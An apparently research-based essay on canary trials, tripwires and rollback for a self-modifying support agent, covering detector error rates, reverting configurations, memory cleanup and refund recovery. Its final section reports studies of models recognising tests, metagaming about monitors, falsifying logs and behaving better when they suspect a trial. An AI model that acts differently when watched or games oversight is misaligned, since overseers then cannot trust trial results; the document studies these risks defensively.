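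A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a model judge that detected 81.5% of unsafe agent runs but flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A cheaper version, which read only the actions that had set off a preliminary check, detected 72.8% of unsafe runs and flagged 5.9% of safe ones. Those judges looked for many kinds of harm, so a detector for one fault might do better, but on the support agent's traffic the cheaper version would raise about 1,180 false alarms a day, which would take nearly 100 hours to read. The test included only 68 safe runs. The company would need about 3,000 harmless transcripts without one false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

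A second detector could help, but it may well flag the same harmless conversations as the first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 98% of the conversations that both flagged would be real disclosures. But the analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite found that model judges' verdicts on the same sessions were strongly related, even after allowing for the correct answer and the session's length.

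False alarms also distort rates. The detector flags about 0.1% of conversations, 21 times the true rate of disclosures. The company can subtract the expected false positives, but if the false-positive rate is 0.105% rather than the assumed 0.1%, the corrected rate is twice the true one. When a rate jumps at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues have the model relabel the same items, and experts check the ones that contributed most, before anyone accepts the change as real.

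### Which alarms may revert the candidate

Automatic reversion makes sense if the expected harm from waiting for a person is greater than the expected harm from reverting a good candidate by mistake. When 4% of alarms are real, there are about 22 false alarms for each true one, so waiting after a true alarm would have to do at least 22 times as much harm as an unnecessary reversion. The disclosures don't meet that standard if a reviewer is available, because a two-hour wait adds only about a twelfth of a disclosure on average, even when the alarm is real. Nearly every alarm from a deterministic tripwire is real, so even modest harm from waiting justifies reverting at once.

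| Tripwire | Main cause of error | What it may do without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A rule that is too broad or has a bug | Block the action and revert the candidate |
| Statistical, with some customers still on the incumbent | Chance, at a rate set in advance | Revert the candidate |
| Statistical, against a past rate | Chance, or a change in customers' requests | Pause further changes and call a person |
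| Judged | Harmless conversations that look faulty | Hold the reply or refund and call a person |

The company should run each deterministic rule on last month's logs before letting it trigger a rollback. A rule that flags shared addresses, for example, may be set off by two members of the same household, and a spending cap that is too low would revert a good candidate during a sale. If the incumbent would also have set off the tripwire, reverting to it won't solve the problem.

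Lonkar likewise lets learned classifiers help sort alarms, but not be the only means of enforcing a requirement that must not be violated. Tallam lists six responses besides allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. A judged alarm about a refund could defer the payment until someone has read the conversation, which would delay an honest customer's refund only briefly. Tallam has built only the core of this system and hasn't tested it with a working agent.

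### Faults that users found first

The clearest published accounts of faults that got past testing concern changes by engineers, not by agents. Anthropic has described six such changes:

| Fault | Went live | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude: stray foreign characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
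| Claude: errors in selecting the next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 and 18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: reasoning lost after an idle hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The first fix for requests going to the wrong servers did not reach every platform until 18 September. Anthropic had changed the default reasoning deliberately, but reversed the change because users preferred better answers to faster ones.

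The last change in the table most resembles one an agent might propose. It added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found nothing wrong. It ran a broader set of tests only after receiving complaints. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

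The tests missed these faults for several reasons. In 2025, Anthropic was already using canary groups, but its evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. In 2026, many employees were using a different build from the public, and an unrelated display change hid the lost-reasoning bug in most of their sessions. Users complained, but Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls to document the change in Claude's behaviour.

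OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar episode. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes complaints that grew from mid-September 2025, although neither the company's own use nor its main product figures showed a problem. An investigation found several small faults but no single large cause. One of the faults made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, which is Fitch's account and not OpenAI's, says that another fault shipped on 1 October and remained after the investigation until Fitch, who found it, reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after release. According to Fitch, the fault could give programs launched by Codex different settings from the user's own, without an obvious error.

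None of these companies reports finding the problem through random audits. Their accounts are good evidence that tests and canaries miss faults, but only indirect evidence that audits would have found them sooner. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

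A support company can rely on complaints even less. Programmers notice when their tools get worse, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to mention it, and someone whose address went to a stranger may never find out. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

### Finding the change responsible

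If the agent changes itself every week and a fault causes one disclosure a day, about 14 more changes will have gone live by the time 1% audits find a disclosure. Every record should therefore include the hash of the configuration that produced it. Once reviewers know what to look for, they can search the old logs, where they should find about 100 earlier disclosures. A configuration with this fault has less than a 0.1% chance of going a week without a disclosure, so the change that caused the fault almost certainly went live in the week of the first one.

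If the logs no longer exist, the company can replay the recorded conversation with the stored configurations. It can test the middle version and then keep halving the remaining range, which would find the first faulty version among 15 in four steps. It has to run each version it tests several times, because the agent may not repeat the mistake every time.

The search finds the change at which the fault began, but not whether that change alone caused it. Anthropic's instruction to write less caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic tested the effect of individual lines by removing them from the prompt. The support company could similarly remove the suspect change from the current configuration, keep the later changes, and see whether the fault disappears.

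Introducing one change at a time makes all this easier, and during a canary nothing else should change, including the lookup tool and the help articles. Extending this rule to full rollout isn't practical, because if each change had to wait 100 days for the audits, the agent could make fewer than four changes a year. Optional settings had multiplied in OpenAI's Codex, so OpenAI removed more than 60 of them to reduce the number of possible causes of a problem. Tibo's team also improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that produced the answer.

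Weekly changes also limit how much evidence the audits can gather about each configuration. Ameur and colleagues point out that a confidence sequence's guarantee applies to one frozen agent, so the count has to restart with each new configuration. At 200 audits a day, a configuration gets 1,400 in its week, half the average number Wald's score needs to detect the rise in wrong refunds. To detect a gradual decline, the company should regularly run the reference configuration on a random sample of recent requests and compare it with the current one. If both do worse than before, the requests, the tools or the underlying model have probably changed, and undoing the agent's changes won't help.

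## Automatic reversion and what it cannot undo

The refund instructions are a text file, so once a tripwire has fired, the company can switch back to the old version within seconds. A full reversion takes longer, because the candidate has customers waiting, payments on the way and a history of things it has already done:

1. Stop sending the candidate new conversations.
2. Settle the conversations and payments in progress.
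3. Restore the last configuration known to be good.
4. Check that the restored agent works.
5. Compensate for side effects as far as possible.
6. Record the alarm, the hashes of both configurations, the time of each step and, once someone has found it, the cause.

Software can carry out the first four steps without waiting for a person. Compensation usually needs people, because it involves asking customers for money or telling them what went wrong.

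### Settling work in progress

If a conversation lasts ten minutes on average, about 139 are open at any moment. When the alarm concerns the rate of wrong refunds, the company can let the candidate finish them, with an expected 0.7 extra wrong refunds. After a disclosure, the company should freeze the open conversations and pass them to the incumbent or to a person, because nobody knows yet whether the fault affects one conversation in 20,000 or one in ten. Whoever takes over has to read what the candidate promised, because the customer will still expect any refund it offered.

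Payments are harder to resolve because the agent may have sent a request and received no answer before the reversion, so nobody knows whether the money has gone out. A second request could pay the customer twice, and dropping the case could leave them unpaid. Chen and colleagues describe AID-Guard, a system that keeps the original authorisation reserved while the outcome is unknown. It allows one new attempt, and only after confirmation that the first request had no effect and can no longer arrive.

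### How MOSS replaces a running agent

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for the next two steps, restoring a version and checking it. The system, also called MOSS, lets an agent rewrite its own source code. The study uses OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through chat services such as Slack. Only one copy of OpenClaw runs, and it depends on its user's sessions and memories, so MOSS has no canary. Instead, MOSS replaces the whole agent at once and relies on rollback if the new version fails.

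MOSS first tests a candidate on the conversations that went wrong. The tests run without access to the user's data, in temporary containers, which are isolated packages of a program and everything it needs to run. If the candidate passes, MOSS asks the user for approval. Once the user approves, a supervisor program restarts the agent from the candidate's image, the stored file from which a container starts. The supervisor runs outside the agent's container because the agent can't start its replacement after it has shut down.

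After the restart, the supervisor checks the agent's health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row pass, it makes the swap permanent. Otherwise, it restores the image that a separate record lists as the last good one. The user's conversations, memories and login details are stored separately, so neither the swap nor a rollback deletes them.

The study reports one complete cycle on two compliance-audit tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, with three attempts per task. One of the four reached 0.90, and the others ended between 0.46 and 0.55, below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75. MOSS had received the same four tasks as the failures to fix, so the scores show that it partly repaired those failures, but not whether anything else got worse. For this run, the researchers had the system approve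 the swap automatically. The new version started normally, and they report no test in which a bad version triggered a rollback, so the reversion procedure remains a sensible design without a published test.

### Crashes, old requests and repeated alarms

A reversion can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure in a canary system for robots controlled by language models. The system keeps one list of the active version of each skill and another of provisional versions on trial. An ordinary rollback clears the second list. But if the program that supplies the canary's measurements crashes, a careless implementation would mark the trial as failed and leave the provisional version in use. The robot would then run an unapproved version with no trial under way to catch its mistakes. ICAN-Deploy therefore clears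 the provisional version before reporting the error.

Qin and colleagues ran 100 canary cycles on a simulated robot arm, injected 50 crashes mid-canary, and checked that the robot's identity hash never changed. That hash covers the names of the robot's skills but not their versions, so that a safety certificate stays valid during a canary. It can't confirm a rollback, because it is identical before, during and after the trial. To confirm one, the support company needs to compare the hash of the full configuration with the one it stored for the incumbent.

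An error handler can't run if the whole machine loses power, so a provisional version should also expire by itself. For example, the company's router could send conversations to the provisional version only while the program in charge of the trial renews that version's permission every minute.

Old requests can cause a different failure. MOSS's supervisor checks every two seconds for a file requesting a swap. If that file also named the version to return to, and an old file was still there after a restart, the supervisor might install a candidate that had already failed, return to a version that no longer worked, and start again. MOSS avoids this loop by reading the rollback target from its separate record, which an old request can't change. Numbering the requests and refusing any that has already run would be a useful second precaution.

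The version before the current one may also have the fault. If audits find a disclosure 14 weeks after the change that caused it, and the agent has changed every week since, 15 versions contain the fault. A rule that goes back one version per alarm would need 15 alarms to reach a version without it. A second alarm soon after a reversion should stop automatic reversion, and the company could then suspend the order lookup until someone finds the change responsible.

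### A healthy process can give wrong answers

MOSS's health probe checks that the container is running, that it has sent a signal in the past 30 seconds and that two status commands succeed. This catches a version that can't start or soon freezes. It doesn't examine anything the agent writes or does, so an agent that granted every refund request would pass.

A probe this short couldn't reliably detect the refund fault even if it recognised wrong refunds perfectly. MOSS can accept a version after three passes five seconds apart, which takes about ten seconds from the first pass. The support agent would receive two or three new conversations in that time. Over the full 90 seconds it would receive 21, with an average of 0.3 wrong refunds among them at the candidate's live rate.

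A configuration shouldn't count as "known good" just because it has passed such a probe. If it did, the new refund instructions would become the rollback target within two minutes of going live, and reverting a week later would restore the fault. The company should keep the incumbent as the target until the candidate has at least passed the canary and the first month of heavy audits, and should keep older versions after that.

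The company should also check the restored agent's behaviour. Matching hashes show that the agent has the right files, but the provider of a rented model may have changed the model, or an outside tool may return its data in a different format. Running the restored agent on a fixed set of test conversations would reveal the larger effects of such changes. The results won't match the old ones exactly, because an agent doesn't always respond to the same input in the same way.

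### Saved copies and rewritten undos

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured how closely a restored agent matches the original. They changed the prompt of an airline support agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, and then restored the saved prompt. They also ran the unchanged agent twice to measure normal variation, and the two runs gave the same result on 95% of 20 test tasks. The restored agent also had 95% agreement with the original. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two agreement rates was about 4 percentage points either way.

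This is expected, since the restored prompt was identical, but it gives operators a standard. A check on a restored agent should require only as much agreement as two runs of the unchanged agent have with each other. Like the replay gate with its 20 comparisons, a check that required the same result on all 20 tasks would often reject a perfectly restored agent by chance.

The results were worse when no saved copy was available, as can happen when an operator trains a model further and overwrites the old weights. Wang and Qi simulated this by hiding the old prompt and having their optimiser write three undos. On 30 training tasks, two runs of the original agent agreed on 98%, while the agents with the undos agreed with the original on 75%, 83% and 90%. On average, their agreement was 16 points lower than that between the two original runs, with a confidence interval from 7 to 27. The three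 undos were close variants of one another, so these results are weak evidence about other ways of writing one.

The gate rejected all three. Without a saved copy, an undo has to pass the same gate that approved the mistake, and that gate might reject a good undo or approve anything. On their own platform, Wang and Qi examined a gate that used a language model to score sets of training examples. The score was supposed to fall when a few starting tasks supplied most of the examples, but in the setting actually in use it was 0.250 in all 40 runs, whatever the imbalance. It was just as constant in 9 of the 37 configurations they tried, and the gate never reported an error. Any operator can use their test for this fault, which is to delete the information the score is supposed to depend on and see whether the score changes.

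Wang and Qi would let a change go live without a person's approval only if the old version is saved and someone has measured how well the gate agrees with a trusted check. If either is missing, their platform records a refusal and the reason, so people can see which changes are waiting. The old version of the refund instructions is easy to save, but the company would still want a person to approve the new one because the instructions control money.

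### Outcomes that changed while an edit was live

Even a perfect rollback does not change the results of conversations that came before it. To measure how many results a change affects, Wang and Qi tested an agent with each of three approved prompt edits on 50 airline tasks. The edits changed the outcome of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, while rerunning the original agent changed 8%. The average for the edits was 17 percentage points higher than for the rerun, with a confidence interval from 8 to 27 points.

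About as many tasks improved as got worse (18 and 20), so the average success rate hardly moved. The 17% measures how widely a change affects outcomes, not its net harm. But an improvement for one customer doesn't help another whose booking went wrong. In the support agent's shadow run, the two versions differed on whether the refund was wrong in 90 of the 10,000 conversations, although the net increase in wrong refunds was only 50. To repair the damage after a reversion, a company has to find the individual cases, and it can't work out how many there are from the change in the average.

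### Requiring a way back before admission

Restoring a prompt is the easy case. A change to an agent's tools or code may alter settings in several places, create files and open network connections, and putting back one file won't reverse all of that. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, therefore propose that no change should enter service without a tested way back. Each change comes with three additions:

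- a program that records the relevant old values before the change takes effect
- a program that uses those values to reverse the change
- a list of everything the change affects

For example, if a change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the new configuration contains only the 60, so the first program has to record the 30. If the setting did not exist before the change, the program has to record that instead, and the undo must delete the setting.

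EvoUndo then applies the change and reverses it from many different starting states, because an undo that works today may fail after other parts of the agent have changed. In the main experiment, the undo had to work from all 10 states in a first set and from at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden sets. EvoUndo also compares the agent before and after the change, and rejects the change if it affected anything not on the list. In a separate test, this comparison detected all 300 effects that the researchers had deliberately left off the lists, with no false alarms on 300 complete lists.

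A language model wrote changes for 600 tasks, and 478 of them improved the agent. Of these, 197 (41%) came with an undo that failed the test. A gate that checked only for improvement would have admitted all 197. None of the changes to simple settings had an undo that failed, but 75 of the 76 useful changes to middleware did. Middleware is a chain of programs that each request passes through. The order matters, so the undo has to put every piece back in the right position.

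The model repaired none of the 197 when given ordinary error messages. Most of them needed operations that its language for writing undos didn't have, such as restoring an item to its old place in a chain. With these operations added, the model repaired 180 within four attempts. On 300 new tasks, raising the number of starting states in the first set from 2 to 20 reduced the observed false-positive rate from 16.8% to zero, but the share of tasks that ended with an approved undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

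Sah and colleagues also compared their method with plain saved copies. They made one change, then a second, and tried to undo only the first:

| Method | Second change in another part of the agent | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole agent | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore a copy of only the parts the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the undo written by the model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

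The full copy always fails here because it erases the second change. Saving the affected parts did better than the written undo in both conditions, and the written undo was never the only method that worked on a task. An operator should therefore save old values wherever possible and use a written undo for things that can't be copied, such as an open network connection. The rule that every change needs a tested way back is still worth keeping, because a saved copy can also be incomplete.

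A company that finds a fault introduced 14 weeks ago will want to remove the change responsible and keep the later ones. However, that combination has never been in service, and some of the later changes may depend on the one removed. The company should treat the combination as a new candidate with its own trial. Until it passes, the last version before the fault is safer to run, even though it lacks 14 weeks of improvements.

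### Memories outlast the configuration

An agent also accumulates memories, learned skills and search indexes, and may pass copies of them to other agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any rollback mechanism. The 27 cover three separate operations: reverting stored information, compensating for a half-finished task and, least often, undoing effects outside the agent.

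While the faulty refund instructions were live, the support agent might have stored a note that customers with late parcels always get their money back. If the company restores only the instructions, the incumbent will read that note and may repeat the candidate's mistakes. MOSS has the same weakness because it keeps the user's data through a swap. This is right for a personal assistant, whose owner would not want to lose months of conversations, but it also keeps whatever a faulty version wrote. A code change may also alter the format of stored data so that the old version can no longer read it.

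Restoring the memory from a saved copy would remove the note, but it would also remove any records of real events made since the copy was saved. If an agent refunds a customer on Tuesday and the only record is in its memory, restoring Monday's copy erases that record, and the agent could pay the customer again. Ding and colleagues propose an agent test that would count such a repeated payment as a failure.

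The company can avoid this choice by storing the two kinds of information separately. Payments and messages belong in the order system, which a reversion does not change. The agent's lessons belong in its memory, each marked with the hash of the configuration that produced it. After a reversion, the company can set aside every lesson from the faulty configuration and keep the rest.

Setting aside the original note may not be enough. Ding and colleagues point out that deletion often affects only one copy, while summaries and search indexes made from it survive. Some systems only make old memories less likely to come up instead of deleting them. A deleted item can also return from a stored conversation, as Kicker's travel itinerary did. The company also needs to block the old source and rebuild any summary or index that drew on it. If the support agent has shared the note with a billing agent,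 the company must do the same for the billing agent, which is possible only if someone recorded who received a copy.

Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish between blocking a harmful action, repairing the stored item behind it, and repairing everything derived from that item. In tests of one system, SafeEvolve, agents never again retrieved the skills it had retired as too risky. That is good evidence that SafeEvolve can repair the stored item, but the tests didn't cover items derived from those skills. Few of the works that Chen and colleagues reviewed test whether derived items are repaired, or check whether a fault comes back once the agent starts changing itself again. After a reversion, the company would be prudent to pause the agent's proposals until someone has examined its memory, because the agent may otherwise use the same notes to propose the same refund rule again.

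### Reclaiming refunds and repairing disclosures

Suppose the refund fault got past the canary and the statistical tripwire fired after 14 days at full rollout. The candidate would have granted about 4,200 wrong refunds by then, 1,400 more than the incumbent would have. With 1% audits, reviewers would have seen about 42 of the 4,200, and the company would have to find the rest before it could ask for the money back.

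If one conversation in ten ends in a refund, there are 28,000 refunds to check. At five minutes each, that takes about 2,300 hours, or 33 minutes for each wrong refund found. For small amounts, the search costs more than it recovers. Some customers will have spent the money, and most of them asked in good faith. The company would probably limit its claims to large refunds and to people who knowingly used a loophole.

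The company can do much less about a disclosure, because it can't make the recipient forget an address. It can warn the customer whose data it revealed, ask the recipient to delete the message, and redirect a parcel that someone might otherwise intercept.

### Which actions need limits before the canary

The harm that remains after a reversion is

*n* × *h* × (1 − *c*),

where *n* is the number of times the fault occurs before the reversion takes effect, *h* is the harm done each time, and *c* is the share of it that compensation can repair. Better detection and faster reversion reduce *n*. But if the alarm goes off only after harm has occurred, *n* is at least 1. For a disclosure, *c* is close to zero, so at least one full disclosure's worth of harm remains however fast the reversion is.

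If even one occurrence of an action is unacceptable, the company needs to control it beforehand by removing the permission, blocking the action in software, or requiring a person's approval. A canary has real effects, so this control has to be in place before the canary starts. Where compensation partly works, as with refunds, limiting the number or total value of the actions may be enough.

The operator can apply this rule by listing every action open to the candidate, along with its undo:

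| Action | Undo | Control before the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a refund | Pay later and apologise | None beyond a record of refusals |
| Granting a refund | Reclaim part of the money, at some cost | Daily cap, and approval for large amounts |
| Sending wrong information | Send a correction, though the customer may have acted already | Approval for messages to many customers |
| Deleting an order record | Restore it from a backup, if there is one | No permission without a tested backup |
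| Revealing another customer's data | None | Access only to the current customer's orders |

Undoing an action also depends on what the system recorded when it happened. Ding and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks because an agent can score full marks after making an irreversible payment, without leaving any record that would help trace and repair it. Wang and Qi recommend tracking real side effects, such as refunds, at the point where the agent calls a tool. The support agent's payment tool could store each refund with the conversation, the configuration's hash and the steps for reclaiming the money.

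A delay can make an action that is hard to undo easy to cancel. If the company holds each refund for a day before paying, then after a reversion it can cancel any wrong refunds that reviewers find among those still waiting. This works best against severe faults, which are detected sooner. A candidate that granted wrong refunds in 5% of canary conversations would trip Wald's test in less than half a day on average, so if reviewers kept pace, the company would still have nearly all the money. For the milder fault that took 14 days to detect, the delay would stop only the last day's 300 of the 4,200 wrong refunds. Honest customers would also wait a day longer for their money, which may be reasonable during a trial but is hard to justify as a permanent rule.

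## Can the agent tell that it is on trial?

Holding each refund for a day protects the company during a trial, but the agent may notice the hold and infer that it is on trial. If it then follows the refund policy more closely than it will after the trial, the canary will understate how often it will break the policy. The size of this distortion depends on which clues the agent notices and whether they change its decisions.

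### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Studies of evaluation awareness measure several things that can vary independently:

- Recognition is the ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually measure it by asking the model directly.
- Verbalised awareness means that the model mentions, in its reasoning or its answer, that it may be in a test.
- Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work.
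- Acting on awareness means making a different decision because of it.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI points out that a model can metagame without believing it is in a test, and can be wrong about who is checking. In one example, a model told not to use code for its calculations reasoned that a monitor might see the code it ran. The support agent could reason the same way about random audits, even if it were sure its customers were real.

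Alignment tests check whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's records of training o3, an earlier reasoning model, show that the share of these tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of training. Its ability to tell tests from real conversations when researchers asked it afterwards did not improve significantly, so it had apparently only become more inclined to mention tests. The rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of these tests.

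The number of such remarks also depends on the stakes. In one test, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned about the evaluation more and more often over the course of training. This increase did not occur when the researchers said that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

### Why silence is weak evidence

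An agent may notice that it is being tested without saying so in the trial log. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats remarks about testing as a lower bound on awareness. It cites work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time. Those models didn't obviously behave as though they were unaware.

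Training can also make the remarks nearly disappear. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in that stretch of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Written remarks about being tested are also easy to miss. OpenAI's model used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, and researchers needed extensive manual reading to spot them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute found no remarks by GPT-5 about being tested, but they couldn't read its reasoning.

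A model may not say when it recognises a test, so researchers can ask it directly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on how often it recognises tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say no study has tested. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. When asked about the purpose of transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure the model. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it classed them as tests more than 89% of the time.

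### How often real conversations look like tests

OpenAI measured recognition, verbalised awareness and metagaming in real conversations, in ordinary tests and in its deployment simulation, which regenerates replies to recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports these rates for GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
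| A detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

In the simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of its mistakes on real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

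This is good evidence that a shadow run on real requests is much harder to recognize as a trial than a gate's written tests are. But the study tested only GPT-5.2, which was also the detector in separate calls, and a different model might notice other clues. The simulated replies continued GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the study didn't test whether a model would notice that a different version had written the earlier answers. The conversations were also ordinary chats, without payments or customer records.

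Suppose a company hides 20 written tests among a day's 19,980 real conversations, and its support agent recognises tests as well as OpenAI's detector does. The agent would suspect all 20 tests and about 1,075 of the real conversations. Although fewer than 2% of its suspicions would be correct, an agent that followed the policy strictly whenever it was suspicious would pass every test and could still behave differently in 95% of its real conversations.

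### Recognition across twelve models

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They wrote the question of whether a transcript was a test in 20 ways, and for each model they used up to five versions that best brought out its ability to tell tests from real use. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model answered "test".

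How well a model separates tests from real use can be measured by the chance that it gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies whose closed models were tested, the newest model did best. An operator whose provider replaces the underlying model therefore can't assume that the agent will still miss the clues it missed before.

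The study also found that how test-like a transcript seems depends partly on which model wrote it, which is a source of error when measuring awareness in a trial. Six models judged transcripts written by each of the six, all supposed to represent real use, and every model rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. If a company compares the candidate's shadow transcripts with the incumbent's live ones, a detector may therefore be reacting to a difference in style.

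### Clues from the environment and from the task

Souly and colleagues separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from clues in the task itself. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and the tools while another is under test. Around it they built a close imitation of Claude Code. They then compared three sets of transcripts:

- real sessions in which the Institute's staff used Claude Code
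- the same kinds of task, run again in the imitation
- invented tasks in which the model could sabotage AI safety research, also run in the imitation

The first two sets differ mainly in their environment. When the models were given a transcript from each and asked which was the test, most did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the models still rated the sabotage tasks as more test-like than the real sessions, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject. The imitation had removed most of the clues in the environment but not those in the task.

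The models sometimes mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Across the invented research tasks, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that mentioned a test often did the task anyway and later treated the situation as real.

Clues in the tasks matter less when the trial uses the same mix of tasks as real service. A request that makes the agent suspicious in a shadow run will probably also make it suspicious after full rollout, so the measured rate should include the effect of that caution. This applies to mirrored refund requests, but the company may have to invent rare, serious cases. A test customer who asks for an ex-partner's address gives the agent a reason to suspect a test, however realistic the order system is.

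Newer models seem to find clues in their environment even when it is a good imitation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISH, a method that runs the model inside the real harness. The system prompt and tool definitions are genuine, but another model writes the user's messages and the tool results. The researchers then showed a copy of the tested model one test transcript and one real one, and asked which was more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript 50% of the time.

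On 24 versions of 12 coding scenarios, the results were:

| Model under test | Test wins with ordinary Petri | Test wins with DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. DISH also left verbalised awareness roughly unchanged, so a real harness alone is not enough to reduce it.

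Ahlqvist and colleagues also used extra compute to improve the outputs of the simulated user and tools. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft, and the simulator continued with the version that looked most like real use. Combining four such rounds with DISH gave the highest win rate for every model in these scenarios, though only 9% for GPT-5.5. The rewriting tended to move tests away from their intended subject, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic.

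To hold the task fixed, the researchers also recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions from their first message. The best single method still won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues found a much smaller gap with older models, although the two studies used different questions and transcripts.

LURE, a different approach that Ahlqvist and colleagues describe but did not test, replays real agent sessions and adds a test request at the end. The support company could take a real conversation about a late parcel and add a request for another customer's order history. Everything before that request would be real, but the request could still seem out of place.

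Mirrored traffic avoids some of these problems, because the operator mainly has to imitate the tools that would otherwise have real effects.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best way to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to change that awareness while keeping the test the same. Researchers try to do this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening patterns in the model's internal activity. Hua reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention tests less often, misaligned responses sometimes became more common.

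*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar experiment from 2026. Suppressing patterns connected with testing and monitoring made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Misuse is probably the most relevant of these to the support agent, since a customer who talks it into an undeserved refund is misusing it.

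But steering may change more than awareness. When OpenAI steered o3 and a version from earlier in its training, the results varied from test to test. In some cases, misaligned actions disappeared whether the researchers pushed the model towards "evaluation" or towards "deployment". OpenAI concluded that this distinction was not the right concept for the model. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which a company that rents its model may not have.

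More realistic tests can change behaviour too. In experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, rewriting tests to be more realistic led to more worrying behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less in GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, refused blunter harmful requests but went along with ones placed inside routine work. The rewriting also made the requests subtler, so the change can't be attributed to test awareness alone.

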